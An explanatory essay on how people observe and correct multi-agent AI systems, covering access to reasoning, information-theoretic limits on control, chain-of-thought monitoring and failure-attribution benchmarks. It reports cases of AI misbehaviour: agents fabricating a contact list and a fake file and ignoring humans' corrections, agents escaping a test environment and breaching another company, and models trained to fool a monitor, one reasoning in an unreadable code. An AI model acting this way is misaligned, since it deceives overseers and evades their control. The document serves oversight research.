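# Keeping a distributed AI system transparent enough for people to correct it

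## What a distributed AI system's internal state is, and how people correct it

A distributed AI system divides its work among several AI agents, which are language models that act in steps. The agents send one another messages, keep memories and use tools such as web search. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a small system of this kind in *How we built our multi-agent research system*, in which a lead agent splits a user's question among three to five subagents that search in parallel and return what they find. Martin and four colleagues (2026) describe a much larger one in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, where a team of 1,000 agents used a shared database to reproduce a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which a computer can check line by line. Most companies are far from that scale. For *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study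 for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted insurers, financial firms, online marketplaces and startups, and found that few of them build agents to coordinate with one another, with coding tools the main exception.

The internal state of a distributed AI system is everything inside it that affects its next action. When the system goes wrong, the people responsible can correct it only to the extent that they can find out what it was doing and why, and the evidence is spread across many places.

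### Eight agents and a wrong report

Suppose an energy ministry asks a system of eight agents how much battery storage the national grid has. Each agent works for eight steps, so the run has 64 steps. Agent 1 divides the country into regions, agents 2 to 7 research one region each, and agent 8 adds up the figures and writes the report. The report gives 9 gigawatts, but the right answer is 4.

At its fifth step, agent 3 opened a planning document, mistakenly counted 6 gigawatts of approved projects as finished (only 1 gigawatt was running), and wrote "6 GW" into a file that all eight agents share. Nobody at the ministry knows this yet, though they may have noticed that the figure of 9 looks high.

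Each agent's context is the text its model receives at a given step, which consists of the instructions, the messages so far and the results of earlier actions. The model has only this text and its training to work from. Agent 8's context contains "6 GW" but not the planning document, so agent 8 has no reason in its context to doubt the figure. A message carries text from one agent to another. A tool call is a request to run a program, like agent 3's request to open the document. Reid and colleagues describe an agent as repeatedly planning, acting and observing, with ordinary software around the model (the "harness") turning its text into actions and the results back into text.

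Memory is text that an agent stores outside its context, for its own later use or for other agents. Anthropic's research system truncates any context longer than 200,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so the lead agent saves its plan to memory before the research begins.

A model may also write out its reasoning before it answers or acts. This text is called its chain of thought, and it can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem, according to OpenAI's documentation page *Reasoning models*. Activations are the numbers that the model's neural network computes internally while it processes an input. A trace is the ordered record of what each agent received, produced and did. A trace of the whole system has to combine the eight agents' traces with the messages they sent each other.

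### Three layers of state, and who can see them

This state has three layers. The outer layer is what passes between agents, including the files they share and the tool calls behind those files. The middle layer is what each model writes while reasoning, and the inner layer is what its network computes. Information can be lost between the inner and outer layers. For example, Agent 3's activations may have reflected the word "approved", and its chain of thought may have mentioned the word in passing, but the shared file contains only a number. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes the same sequence as a chain from internal computation to written reasoning to an outside monitor (a person or program that reads evidence about a system and flags problems). For agents, the chain continues into actions, and each link has its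 own limits.

What people can see of the system depends on their role. The user asks the question and reads the report. The operator runs the system, the developer trains the underlying model, and an outside auditor works for neither the operator nor the developer. The operator and developer are often different organizations. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) notes that the provider of an agent and the provider of its model may be separate legal entities with different duties under the EU's AI Act.

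| | What passes between agents | Written reasoning | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | The final report, plus any progress updates the operator displays | A summary or nothing | Nothing |
| Operator renting a hosted model | Messages, files and tool calls, if it logs them | A summary or nothing | Nothing |
| Developer hosting the model | Whatever the agents send to the model and get back | The full text | Everything, if it records them |
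| Outside auditor | Usually just the model's answers to the auditor's own queries | Sometimes the full text | Usually nothing |

*Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* (2026) considers an operator that accesses its model through a vendor's service. The operator may be able to log inputs, outputs and tool calls at its own gateway, if the contract allows it. It has no access to the model's activations or weights (the learned numbers that define the model), and the vendor may update the model during use.

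Developers limit access to the written reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, another documentation page, no setting returns the raw chain of thought. An operator can request a summary, which a second model writes, but the newest models return an empty field by default. The reply also includes an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which the operator must send back unchanged for the model to continue from it. The operator therefore stores part of its own agents' state but cannot read it. OpenAI also offers only optional summaries for its hosted models. However, its *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains that whoever runs its open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, can access the raw text.

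Outside auditors often see little more than users do. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that outside evaluators often have only black-box access, which lets them query a model and read its outputs, sometimes including chains of thought, and that they get days when they might want weeks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls black-box access typical of most current third-party evaluations. The company's own teams usually have white-box access, which lets them inspect weights and activations. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) argue in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that even these teams miss things, because users and outside researchers run into behaviour that may never appear in a controlled test.

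### Correction as a loop

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, model human oversight as a control loop, in which people keep adjusting what they do according to feedback about its effects. Overseers monitor the system, assess the risk, decide, and intervene. Then they monitor again, because the intervention has changed what there is to see. Their worked example is a radiologist who checks an AI tool's reading of a head scan and overrides it when it is wrong. With one tool and one scan, whoever finds the error more or less knows where it is. With eight agents, finding the source is a job in itself, so it makes sense to divide the loop into five steps:

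1. Observe. The operator's staff collect the report, the shared file, the messages and whatever reasoning the developer lets them read.
2. Detect. Someone, or some monitoring program, compares the 9 gigawatts with an official statistic and flags the difference.
3. Locate. The staff work back through the 64 steps to agent 3's fifth, a task that researchers call failure attribution.
4. Repair. They correct the file and the report, and perhaps instruct the agents to record the date and status of every figure.
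5. Verify. They run the system again, to see whether the total comes out right and whether the new instruction has broken anything else.

Theorems on feedback show that the amount of observation limits how much correction is possible, but practical obstacles arise before that limit is reached. According to Gaube and colleagues, monitoring succeeds only if the right information is available and the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly. Intervention requires someone with the authority and skill to act, and an action that would work in the situation. For example, a ministry official may see that 9 gigawatts is too high but be unable to correct it without access to the shared file.

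Corrections also differ in how much they fix. Changing 9 to 4 fixes one report, and Gaube and colleagues would count it as real-time oversight. Changing how the agents record figures is part of what they call systemic oversight, which is usually done by different people, such as the system's designers, who look at many runs together. The official may be able to correct the report but only request a change to how the agents record figures.

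The framework came out of a 2025 research seminar. Gaube and colleagues then tried it as a planning template in hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. In the hiring case, it revealed a risk that two overseers would each leave the job to the other. This is decent evidence that the loop helps people plan oversight, but it doesn't show how many errors the resulting oversight catches.

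### Why distribution makes this harder

Suppose the ministry's operator has logged everything and all eight logs are in plain English. Agent 3's log contains a planning document and a figure taken from it. Agent 8's log contains six regional figures and a correct sum. Each log makes sense by itself. A reader can find the error only by comparing the document in Agent 3's log with the figure's label in Agent 8's log, and neither log contains any sign that this comparison is needed.

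Reid and colleagues list "distributed multi-agent state" as a risk factor, meaning that context, reasoning and decisions are scattered across several agents and handoffs, and no single record holds them all. They connect it with two failures. Investigators cannot establish which agent caused an outcome, and reviewers cannot work out what the system as a whole did, even when every agent's log is legible. Gaube and colleagues likewise argue that, in oversight generally, monitoring suffers when the relevant signs are "hidden, delayed, or fragmented across systems".

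Even the people who design every agent in a system may not know what the system did on a particular day. Users of Anthropic's research system complained that its agents missed obvious information, and the engineers could not tell whether the cause was bad search queries, poor sources or failing tools. They could diagnose such failures after adding full tracing, though Anthropic gives no figures.

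Agents can also influence each other through shared memory, which a log of messages can miss. Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a contact list of 93 people. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look the list up, Sonnet created an empty file with a name that made it look like an export of the list. Every agent that later came across the file treated it as proof that the list existed. The four agents searched for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was no list, and each spent more than eight hours on the search before a human stepped in to end it. The humans had easily completed the first two steps of the loop, but their repair failed. Reid and colleagues attribute this to stored files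 and memories that kept reinforcing the agents' false belief.

Reid and colleagues found customer-facing systems in which only one agent is active at a time and each passes the entire original context to the next, so little information can be lost. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) finds that agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat one another as tool calls, with defined inputs and outputs, but have trouble when they must deal with each other as long-lived peers. It also warns that quirks which are harmless in one agent might compound across many. A full trace is hardest to assemble when the agents belong to different organisations, because each organisation's logs stop at its own boundary. Unless the organisations set up shared records, nobody can put the whole trace together.

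### Transparency and legibility

Transparency is how much of the system's internal state the people responsible for it can access, and legibility is how well they can understand what they access. A system can have either property without the other.

An open-weight model is highly transparent because anyone with the hardware can run it and record every activation. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) counts this openness as a gain for outside inspection. But the recording is an enormous table of numbers, and an investigator looking for agent 3's mistake could do almost nothing with it until someone works out what the numbers represent.

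The reasoning summaries that hosted models return, by contrast, are short and clear. Anthropic's documentation states that they preserve the key ideas of the original reasoning, but an operator has to take this on trust because they cannot see the original. If the second model left the word "approved" out of its summary of agent 3's reasoning, the summary would read just as well.

### Three ways in which the evidence can shrink

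People can also lose evidence that they have now. Agents today exchange text, but they can instead exchange vectors, which are lists of numbers from inside one model that another model takes in directly. The outermost layer then becomes as hard to read as the innermost. Instead of "6 GW", agent 3 would pass on a vector that no official could check against a planning document.

Models may also write down less of their reasoning. Reid and colleagues call it "somewhat fortuitous" that today's agents reason in human language, which they do because they were trained on human text. Further training for performance may push models to reason and communicate with one another in ways that are more efficient but harder for people to read.

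Developers can also withhold access, even after a serious incident. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) describe how autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Three researchers conducted the only external investigation, working at OpenAI's offices for six days. They were limited to seven questions set in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information from their report.

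## How much correction a given amount of information allows

The energy ministry's staff can see that 9 gigawatts is too high, but the error could be in any of the run's 64 steps. Information theory offers a way to measure their uncertainty, how much a log or a chain of thought would reduce it, and how much correction that reduction makes possible.

### Measuring what a record is worth

Entropy is a measure of uncertainty. For a quantity X that takes each value x with probability p(x), it is

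H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

and its unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has none. If all 64 steps are equally likely to contain the fault, the entropy of its location is log₂ 64, or 6 bits. Six yes-or-no questions are then enough to find it, as long as each one halves the number of candidates. Staff who can rule out agents 1 and 8 in advance start a little lower, with 48 candidates and about 5.6 bits.

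Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Cao and Feito (2012), in *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems*, write it as

I(X;C) = H(X) − H(X|C)

where H(X|C) is the average entropy that X still has for someone who knows C. Suppose C is a record that identifies the agent at fault but not the step. Eight steps remain possible, which is 3 bits of uncertainty, so the record has supplied the other 3.

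| What the record identifies | Bits gained | Bits left | Chance that one guess is right | Suspect steps to redo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither agent nor step | 0 | 6 | 1 in 64 | 64 |
| The agent only | 3 | 3 | 1 in 8 | 8 |
| The agent and the step | 6 | 0 | Certain | 1 |

Two records supply the sum of their separate information only if they don't overlap. Cao and Feito review work on controllers that observe a system repeatedly, where each new observation reduces the system's entropy only by the information that earlier ones had not supplied. A record of the agent's name and a record of the step number supply 3 bits each, or 6 together, but a second record of the same name adds nothing. The logs of a distributed system overlap a good deal because every message appears in both the sender's log and the receiver's.

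### Touchette and Lloyd's limit

Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000) proves a limit on how much of a system's entropy a controller can remove. A controller is any person or device that acts on the system to change its state. It can act without observing that state (open-loop control) or choose its action based on what it observes (closed-loop, or feedback, control). Their 2004 paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, compares open-loop control to a hand brake, which does the same thing whatever state the system is in.

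Let X be the system's state before the action, X′ its state afterwards, and C the controller's choice of action. The entropy that the controller removes is ΔH = H(X) − H(X′). For a controller with feedback, the theorem is

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C)

where ΔH_open is the most entropy that any of the available actions could remove without observation. Each bit of information that the controller gathers is therefore worth at most one extra bit of entropy reduction.

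The proof in the longer paper treats a controller with feedback as a collection of controllers without it. Once the controller has observed the system and chosen action c, it applies that fixed action to a system whose uncertainty has changed from H(X) to H(X|c). The action can remove at most ΔH_open of that uncertainty, so on average over the possible actions, at least H(X|C) − ΔH_open remains. An outsider who doesn't know which action the controller chose is at least as uncertain as that. The total reduction is therefore at most H(X) − H(X|C), which is the mutual information, plus ΔH_open. ΔH_open has to be the maximum over every possible starting distribution, because observation narrows the distribution that the action works on, and an action may remove more entropy from the narrowed distribution than from the original one.

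Touchette and Lloyd illustrate the theorem with a system that has two states, 0 and 1. The controller can leave the state alone or flip it. Suppose the two states are equally likely at the start and the controller wants state 0. A flip only swaps the two probabilities, so without observation neither action reduces the entropy, and ΔH_open is zero. With observation, the controller flips the state whenever it reads a 1. If its readings are always right, the system ends in state 0 every time and feedback has removed the full 1 bit. If a reading is wrong with probability e, the system ends in the wrong state with probability e, and the entropy that remains is

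H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂ (1 − e)

With a 10% reading error, feedback removes about 0.53 bits and leaves about 0.47. With a 50% error, the reading is no better than a coin toss, and feedback removes nothing. In all three cases the reduction equals the mutual information, so the controller does as well as the theorem allows.

A controller can also fall far short of the limit the theorem sets. Suppose the system is already in the right state 95% of the time, which gives it an entropy of only 0.29 bits. A sensor with a 10% error still supplies about 0.12 bits of information. But a controller that always acts on this sensor's reading will leave the system in the wrong state 10% of the time instead of 5%, raising the entropy to 0.47 bits, so it would do better to leave the system alone. The same problem can arise with monitors that look for rare faults in AI agents. A monitor that is right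 90% of the time can still do damage if people respond to each alarm with a change that breaks sound steps.

### What later analysis cannot restore

Suppose the record identifies agent 3 but not the step, and the ministry hires a better analyst or gives the record to a stronger model. The data-processing inequality limits what this can achieve. If X is the fault's location, Y is the record and Z is any conclusion that someone draws from the record alone, then

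I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

A conclusion drawn only from the record adds no information about the fault, so the record and the conclusion together carry exactly I(X;Y), the same as the record alone. The conclusion by itself cannot carry more than the two together. If the record gives no hint of which step was at fault, even the best analyst has only a one-in-eight chance of guessing it.

Control engineers face the same problem with sensors. In *How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) study systems with noisy or distorted sensors and point out that a sensor may lose essential information "regardless of the downstream estimator or controller".

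The inequality applies to conclusions drawn from the record alone. An analyst can gain new information by opening the original planning document, or by running agent 3 again and watching it. These options may not last, because web pages change and a vendor may update a hosted model without keeping the old version available.

The inequality also doesn't account for how hard the information is to extract. A program that finds the word "approved" on page 40 of a log adds no information in this sense, but it may save the staff a day. Likewise, a summary written only from a chain of thought can't contain more information about the fault than the chain of thought does, but an official with ten minutes may learn more from the summary.

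### Errors that grow while people look for them

Touchette and Lloyd's theorem covers one observation and one action. In a system that keeps running, an error can grow in the meantime, and then people need information at a certain rate. The data-rate theorem gives the minimum for linear systems, in which each step multiplies the existing error by a fixed factor. As Li and colleagues state it, the controller must receive at least

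R = Σ log₂ |λᵢ|

bits per step, where the λᵢ are the system's growth factors (its eigenvalues) and the sum covers only those of size 1 or more. An error that doubles at every step needs at least 1 bit per step.

*Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (Kostina, Peres and colleagues, 2018) shows that when a system's error grows by a factor *a* per step and random disturbances add to it, a sensor must be able to send at least as many different messages as the whole-number part of *a*, plus one, to stabilize the system. Two messages, or one bit, are therefore enough when *a* is at least 1 but less than 2.

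The case a = 1.5 shows how one bit per step can be enough. Suppose each disturbance is at most 1 in size and the error is between −C and C. One bit gives the error's sign, which halves the range, and the controller corrects for the middle of the remaining half. This leaves an error of at most C/2. The system multiplies that by 1.5 and the disturbance adds up to 1, so the new error is at most 0.75C + 1. After many steps, this bound settles at 4. With a = 2, the growth exactly cancels the halving, and the bound increases by 1 at every step. When disturbances have no maximum size, Kostina and colleagues have the sensor occasionally use a bit to check whether the error is still inside the expected range. If it isn't, the controller stops correcting and widens the range until it contains the error again.

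Exceeding the minimum rate does not guarantee control. Li and colleagues prove that the same minimum holds for noisy and nonlinear sensors, but their proof that the error eventually vanishes needs further conditions. One is an extra margin of information when the remaining uncertainty has an irregular shape. If the ministry's staff have narrowed the storage figure to either 4 or 9 gigawatts, only 1 bit of uncertainty is left, but picking the wrong figure would put them off by 5 gigawatts.

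Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues (2026) prove a more general result, which covers random and nonlinear systems, in *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control*. To hold a system in a steady condition, a controller needs information at least as fast as the system's entropy would start to grow if the controller stopped. Their simplest example is a single bit that flips at random. Keeping the bit in the right state half the time takes no information. From their formula, keeping it there 70% of the time takes at least 0.49 bits of information in the average interval between flips, 90% takes at least 2.5 bits, and 99% takes at least 6.5.

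A team of language models is not a linear system, and using Leighton and colleagues' formula would require measuring how fast the team's entropy grows when nobody intervenes. The ministry therefore can't work out from these theorems alone how often to check its agents. But the theorems do show that people have to look more often when an error spreads faster by itself. In the AI Village case, the misleading file kept strengthening the agents' false belief while people were trying to correct it. A log that arrives after the run is too late to stop an error from spreading during it.

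### How much a monitor can gain from a chain of thought

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, apply this kind of analysis to language models. Their monitor reads a model's chain of thought and judges some property of the output that follows, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. They compare two ideal monitors, one that reads the prompt and the chain of thought and one that reads only the prompt. The gain in accuracy from the chain of thought, δ, satisfies

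0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2I)

where I is the mutual information between the chain of thought and the property for someone who already has the prompt. Here the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. If I = 0.02, the gain is at most √0.04, or 0.2. A monitor that is right 70% of the time from the prompt alone could then reach 90% at best.

The bound is loose. In Touchette and Lloyd's example with a 10% reading error, the reading supplies 0.37 nats, so the bound allows a gain of up to 0.86. The actual gain is 0.4, from 50% accuracy to 90%. At 0.5 nats or more the bound allows a gain of 1, the maximum possible, so it is useful only when the chain of thought contains less information than that. Even then, a small amount of information can allow a sizeable gain, because the bound scales with the square root of the information. If the information falls by a factor of 100, the bound falls only by a factor of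 10.

Any gain requires some information, and that information must bear on the property being monitored. Anwar and colleagues divide what a chain of thought reveals about the output into a part that bears on this property and a part that doesn't. For example, Agent 3's reasoning might make it obvious that the agent is about to enter a figure for its region, in gigawatts, rounded to a whole number. All of that is information about the output, but none of it helps a monitor judge whether the projects are finished. A model that can solve a task only by reasoning in writing must put some information about its answer into the text, which is a reason for hope, but that information may not be what the monitor needs.

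Real monitors also fall short of the ideal ones, and Anwar and colleagues trace the shortfall to two errors. The information gap is the monitor's failure to predict the model's output from its reasoning. If agent 3 reasoned in a private shorthand, a monitor might not predict that the agent would write "6 GW". The elicitation error is the monitor's failure to judge the output correctly even when it has predicted it. A monitor might predict "6 GW" but let it pass because nobody had told it that approved projects don't count. If ε is the sum of the two errors, each measured in nats, the real monitor's accuracy is within √(2ε) of the ideal monitor's.

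The two errors need different remedies. A monitor that uses the agent's own model to predict the output has no information gap, because it interprets the reasoning just as the agent does. But a copy of agent 3 might well repeat agent 3's mistake about approved projects. That would be an elicitation error, which calls for a more capable monitor, more computation or clearer instructions. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the larger problem for current models, which are not good at reasoning in code. They cite monitors that accepted misleading rationalisations or followed instructions planted in the text.

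Their experiments partly support the theory. They trained models with 7 billion parameters on tasks that allowed cheating, and rewarded them for looking innocent to a monitor. In a programming task, the monitor's accuracy and the estimated mutual information between reasoning and output fell together, with a correlation of 0.84. The correlation was 0.48 in a mathematics task and only 0.08 in translating theorems into the proof language Lean, where the amount of information barely predicted the monitor's accuracy.

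A smaller model produced reasoning that contained information its monitor could not use. Anwar and colleagues rewarded the model for solving equations, for making the monitor expect a wrong answer, and for keeping its reasoning informative about its answers. In one of five runs, the model began to reason in a code that the monitor could not follow. Based on the model's own predictions, its reasoning in this run contained more information about the answers than in any other. However, the model failed at the equations, so the run is evidence that a monitor can miss information in a model's reasoning, but not that models can hide competent reasoning this way.

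The analysis covers properties of the model's output. Anwar and colleagues are unsure whether it extends to properties of the model itself, such as awareness of its situation.

### Does concealment cut off correction?

Even together, these limits do not show that a system which conceals its internal state has cut off the feedback that correction depends on.

Outputs still carry information, and the theorems apply equally to evidence from inside and outside a system. If the ministry's report lists all six regional figures, an official can compare them with regional statistics and notice that only agent 3's region is wrong. This comparison supplies the same 3 bits as a log that names the agent. When the question is about a property of the output, the chain of thought adds no information for an ideal monitor that reads the output. Anwar and colleagues note that it can still help a real monitor,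 because the evidence may be easier to find in the reasoning. The reasoning can also be available before the agent acts. A national total alone is much less useful than the regional figures. The figure of 9 shows that something went wrong, but when every step could equally well have caused the error, the total supplies none of the 6 bits needed to locate it.

Some corrections need no knowledge of the state, and the theorem accounts for them in the term ΔH_open. Touchette and Lloyd explain that the controller in the two-state example needs information because neither of its actions merges the two states into one. An action that set the state to 0, whatever it was before, would remove the full bit without any observation. Shutting down or restarting a system is this kind of action. If the ministry's operator deletes the shared file and restarts the run, it begins from the same clean state whichever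 of the 64 possible faults occurred, and nobody needs to read a log. Restricting permissions also requires no knowledge of the state. If agents need a person's approval to write to the shared file, the operator has limited the spread of bad figures without knowing which agent will produce one.

This is the most serious objection, because the theorem requires no observation wherever a full reset is available. But the theorem leaves out the drawbacks of a reset. A restart discards 63 sound steps along with the faulty one. If the planning document is ambiguous, agent 3 may misread it again. The reset also has to reach every place that holds the fault. Restarting the AI Village agents would have left the misleading file in their shared storage, where they could have found it again. Unless the operator restarts the system on a fixed schedule, someone also has to observe enough of it to notice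 a reason for a restart.

Another difficulty is that entropy measures uncertainty, not harm. In the two-state example, a sensor that is always wrong removes as much entropy as a perfect one, because the controller always ends up in state 1, even though that is the wrong state. A system that reported "9 gigawatts" to the ministry on every run would also have zero entropy. Touchette and Lloyd describe the ability to limit entropy as a prerequisite for control and acknowledge that control takes more. Their longer paper mentions other criteria a controller might pursue, such as the distance to a target.

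The value of information depends on the criterion used. Cao and Feito describe devices that push microscopic particles in one direction by switching a force on and off. If the controller gains information I from each measurement, the flow of particles can increase by at most an amount proportional to √I, and the power output by at most an amount proportional to I. The rate of one bit for one bit applies to entropy and does not measure how much damage information prevents.

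These objections narrow the claim to precise corrections. To remove a fault and keep the sound work around it, people have to know where the fault is, and they can learn this only by observing something inside or outside the system. Without that knowledge they can still act, but they have to throw away more. A restart sets the ministry back an afternoon. The operator of a 1,000-agent team halfway through a long proof would lose far more, and would have a strong reason to put off the restart while the error spread.

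## Recording the agents' work and finding the step that failed

To correct agent 3's figure without discarding the other 63 steps, the ministry's staff need a trace that contains evidence of the mistake and a way to find the mistake in it. Researchers test methods for finding mistakes on benchmarks, which are collections of failed runs whose faulty agent and step are already known. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called TraceElephant, whose traces include what each agent received as well as what it produced.

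### What a trace must hold

A TraceElephant trace begins with information about the whole run and then gives one record for each step. For the ministry's run, the fields would be:

| Field | What it holds | What the staff could not tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The ministry's question | Whether "storage" meant running projects only |
| Agent configuration | Each agent's instructions and tools | Whether any agent had the job of checking figures |
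| System design | Documentation and code | Whether the software dropped part of a message |
| Step and agent | A step number and a name | Who acted, and in what order |
| Full input | Everything the model received at that step | Whether agent 1 had told agent 3 to count approved projects |
| Output | What the model wrote in response | What agent 3 concluded |
| Tool calls | Each tool's name, arguments, result and status | Whether the document was wrong or agent 3 misread it |

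If the operator numbers the steps agent by agent, agent 3's fifth step is step 21. A shortened record of it might look like this:

```json
{
  "step_id": 21,
  "agent_id": 3,
  "agent_name": "Region2Researcher",
  "input_context": "Find out how much battery storage region 2 has. Write the total to the shared file.",
  "output_content": "Region 2 has 6 GW of battery storage.",
  "tool_logs": [
    {
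      "tool_name": "open_document",
      "input_arguments": "Region 2 storage plan",
      "outputs": "Approved projects: 6 GW (1 GW in operation)",
      "execution_status": "success"
    },
    {
      "tool_name": "write_file",
      "input_arguments": "Region 2: 6 GW",
      "outputs": "Saved",
      "execution_status": "success"
    }
  ]
}
```

Both tool calls succeeded, and the document does mention 6 gigawatts, so nothing in this record looks like a failure. The mistake shows up only in a comparison with agent 8's report.

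Chen and colleagues collected their traces with a small program that sits between the agents and the model. It records each request and reply as it passes them along, so the agents' code doesn't have to change. It also records tool calls where the system exposes them. An operator that rents a hosted model could use the same method, though the record would still lack any reasoning that the developer withholds. Chen and colleagues argue that the more important gap in earlier benchmarks was the missing inputs, because outputs show the order of events but not what information each agent had when it acted.

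Ordinary logs can show that a run failed without showing which step caused the failure. In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) generated 216 faulty runs in which one component chooses a valid reference to the wrong record, such as another customer's order. Later steps update that record, and the error is detected only in a final check. Five language models examined these runs. With every field visible, they detected almost all the failures and named the exact step at fault in 34% to 97% of them. With only the fields that have a direct equivalent in OpenTelemetry or OpenInference, two common logging standards, the models still detected nearly every failure, but none named the right step more than 0.5% of the time. They almost always named the later update to the wrong record instead of the choice that caused it.

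Step accuracy fell to zero for every model when Zhu and Pu hid only the content of the decisions. This was partly because they built the faulty runs in pairs that look identical without that content, so even an ideal reader could have scored only 50%. Hiding where the references came from lowered step accuracy by 19 to 80 percentage points, depending on the model.

They also tested whether models report that a record is inconclusive, instructing them to do so if the evidence fitted more than one origin of the failure. On detailed but ambiguous records, Claude Opus 5 still named a single origin 12.5% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 44%, GPT-5.5 88%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max 100%. Asking the models to rule out alternatives before answering lowered the rates to 0% for Claude Opus 5, 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 39% for GPT-5.5, but did not change the other two. A confident diagnosis is therefore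 poor evidence that the record contains the answer.

### Which step counts as the one that failed

Several steps may contribute to a failure, so researchers need a rule for choosing one. Chen and colleagues define the decisive step as the earliest step after which failure is inevitable:

t* = min { t : every feasible continuation after step t fails }

The agent that acts at t* is responsible. In the ministry's run, no later agent is assigned to check regional figures, so step 21 is decisive and agent 3 is responsible.

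Suppose instead that agent 1 had told agent 8 to check each figure against its source. Agent 3's error would then have been recoverable until agent 8 failed to check, so the blame would move to agent 8 at that step. Chen and colleagues shift blame this way only when a later component is explicitly responsible for catching the error. If any chance of recovery counted, an early step would hardly ever be decisive, because a later agent could always happen to reopen the planning document. To apply the rule, the staff need each agent's instructions, which a log of outputs doesn't include.

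The earlier Who&When benchmark (2025) instead defines the decisive error as the earliest one whose correction would have made the run succeed, as Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. Under this rule, agent 3 stays responsible even if agent 8 skipped a check, because a correct figure at step 21 would have produced a correct report. The two benchmarks could therefore attribute the same failure to different agents.

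### Five ways of searching 220 failures

Chen and colleagues ran three systems on public test tasks. Captain-Agent assembles a new team of agents for each task. Magentic-One has a fixed team led by an orchestrator agent that plans and assigns the work. SWE-Agent is a single agent for software engineering, and Chen and colleagues treat its planning, coordination and tool use as separate components. Of 380 runs, 220 failed: 85 from Captain-Agent, 91 from Magentic-One and 44 from SWE-Agent.

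Three people with experience debugging such systems independently marked the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. They then discussed the uncertain cases until all three agreed.

Chen and colleagues tested five methods on these failures. Three of them simply show the trace to a language model. The all-at-once method puts the whole trace in one prompt. The step-by-step method reveals one step at a time, and the model stops when it thinks it has reached the fault. In binary search, the model chooses which half of the trace contains the fault, then repeats the process on that half.

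Another method has an agent investigate. The agent can list the outputs of all steps, open the full input and output of any one step, and submit an answer. In the ministry's run, it might notice that region 2's figure is much larger than the others and then open step 21.

The last method adds an experiment. The investigating agent picks up to three steps that may have caused the failure and predicts what each would have produced without the mistake. The system then runs again up to the suspected step, where the recording program changes the request to steer the agent away from the mistake. The investigator checks over the next three steps whether the prediction comes true and the old symptoms don't return. Chen and colleagues stop after three steps because many failures come from the system's design, so a good correction may not save the whole run, and because random variation builds up over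 longer stretches. The experiment can therefore show that a step caused trouble soon afterwards, but not that correcting it would have made the run succeed.

The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, over the three systems. The main experiments used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and tested each method with and without the task's correct result.

| Method | Agent, correct result known | Step, correct result known | Agent, result unknown | Step, result unknown |
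|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 62.2 | 28.1 | 58.0 | 22.7 |
| Step by step | 60.9 | 16.7 | 54.0 | 12.5 |
| Binary search | 38.9 | 12.9 | 37.4 | 9.1 |
| Navigating agent | 65.9 | 30.3 | 59.1 | 26.1 |
| Navigating agent with re-runs | 66.7 | 33.3 | 60.6 | 27.6 |

The navigating agent identifies the right agent about two times in three but the right step less than one time in three. The step result is still far better than chance, since a random guess in a 25-step run would be right 4% of the time. Re-running adds three percentage points to step accuracy and less than one to agent accuracy. Chen and colleagues suggest that a complete trace already contains most of what an investigator needs to know about the agents' roles.

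Binary search does worst, although it would be the most efficient method if every answer were right. One wrong answer permanently sends the search into the wrong half. If each answer is right two-thirds of the time, five answers in a row will all be right only 13% of the time, which is about what binary search scored.

Chen and colleagues then removed the inputs and the information about the whole run from the trace. The navigating agent's accuracy fell from 0.66 to 0.54 in identifying the agent responsible for the failure, and from 0.30 to 0.17 in identifying the step. Step accuracy depended more on the inputs, falling to 0.19 without them and to 0.23 without only the information about the whole run.

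Who&When, which holds 184 failures from 127 systems, records only the agents' outputs. According to Chen and colleagues, developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of these failures from outputs alone. Chen and colleagues reran the original system for one such failure to recover the missing inputs, which resolved most of the ambiguity. On their own benchmark, the all-at-once method scored 51% for identifying the agent and 16% for identifying the step when it was given only outputs. Who&When had reported 51% to 54% and about 13% with the same model. The similar scores suggest that the better results on full traces come from the extra information rather than from easier failures.

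### Following an error from agent to agent

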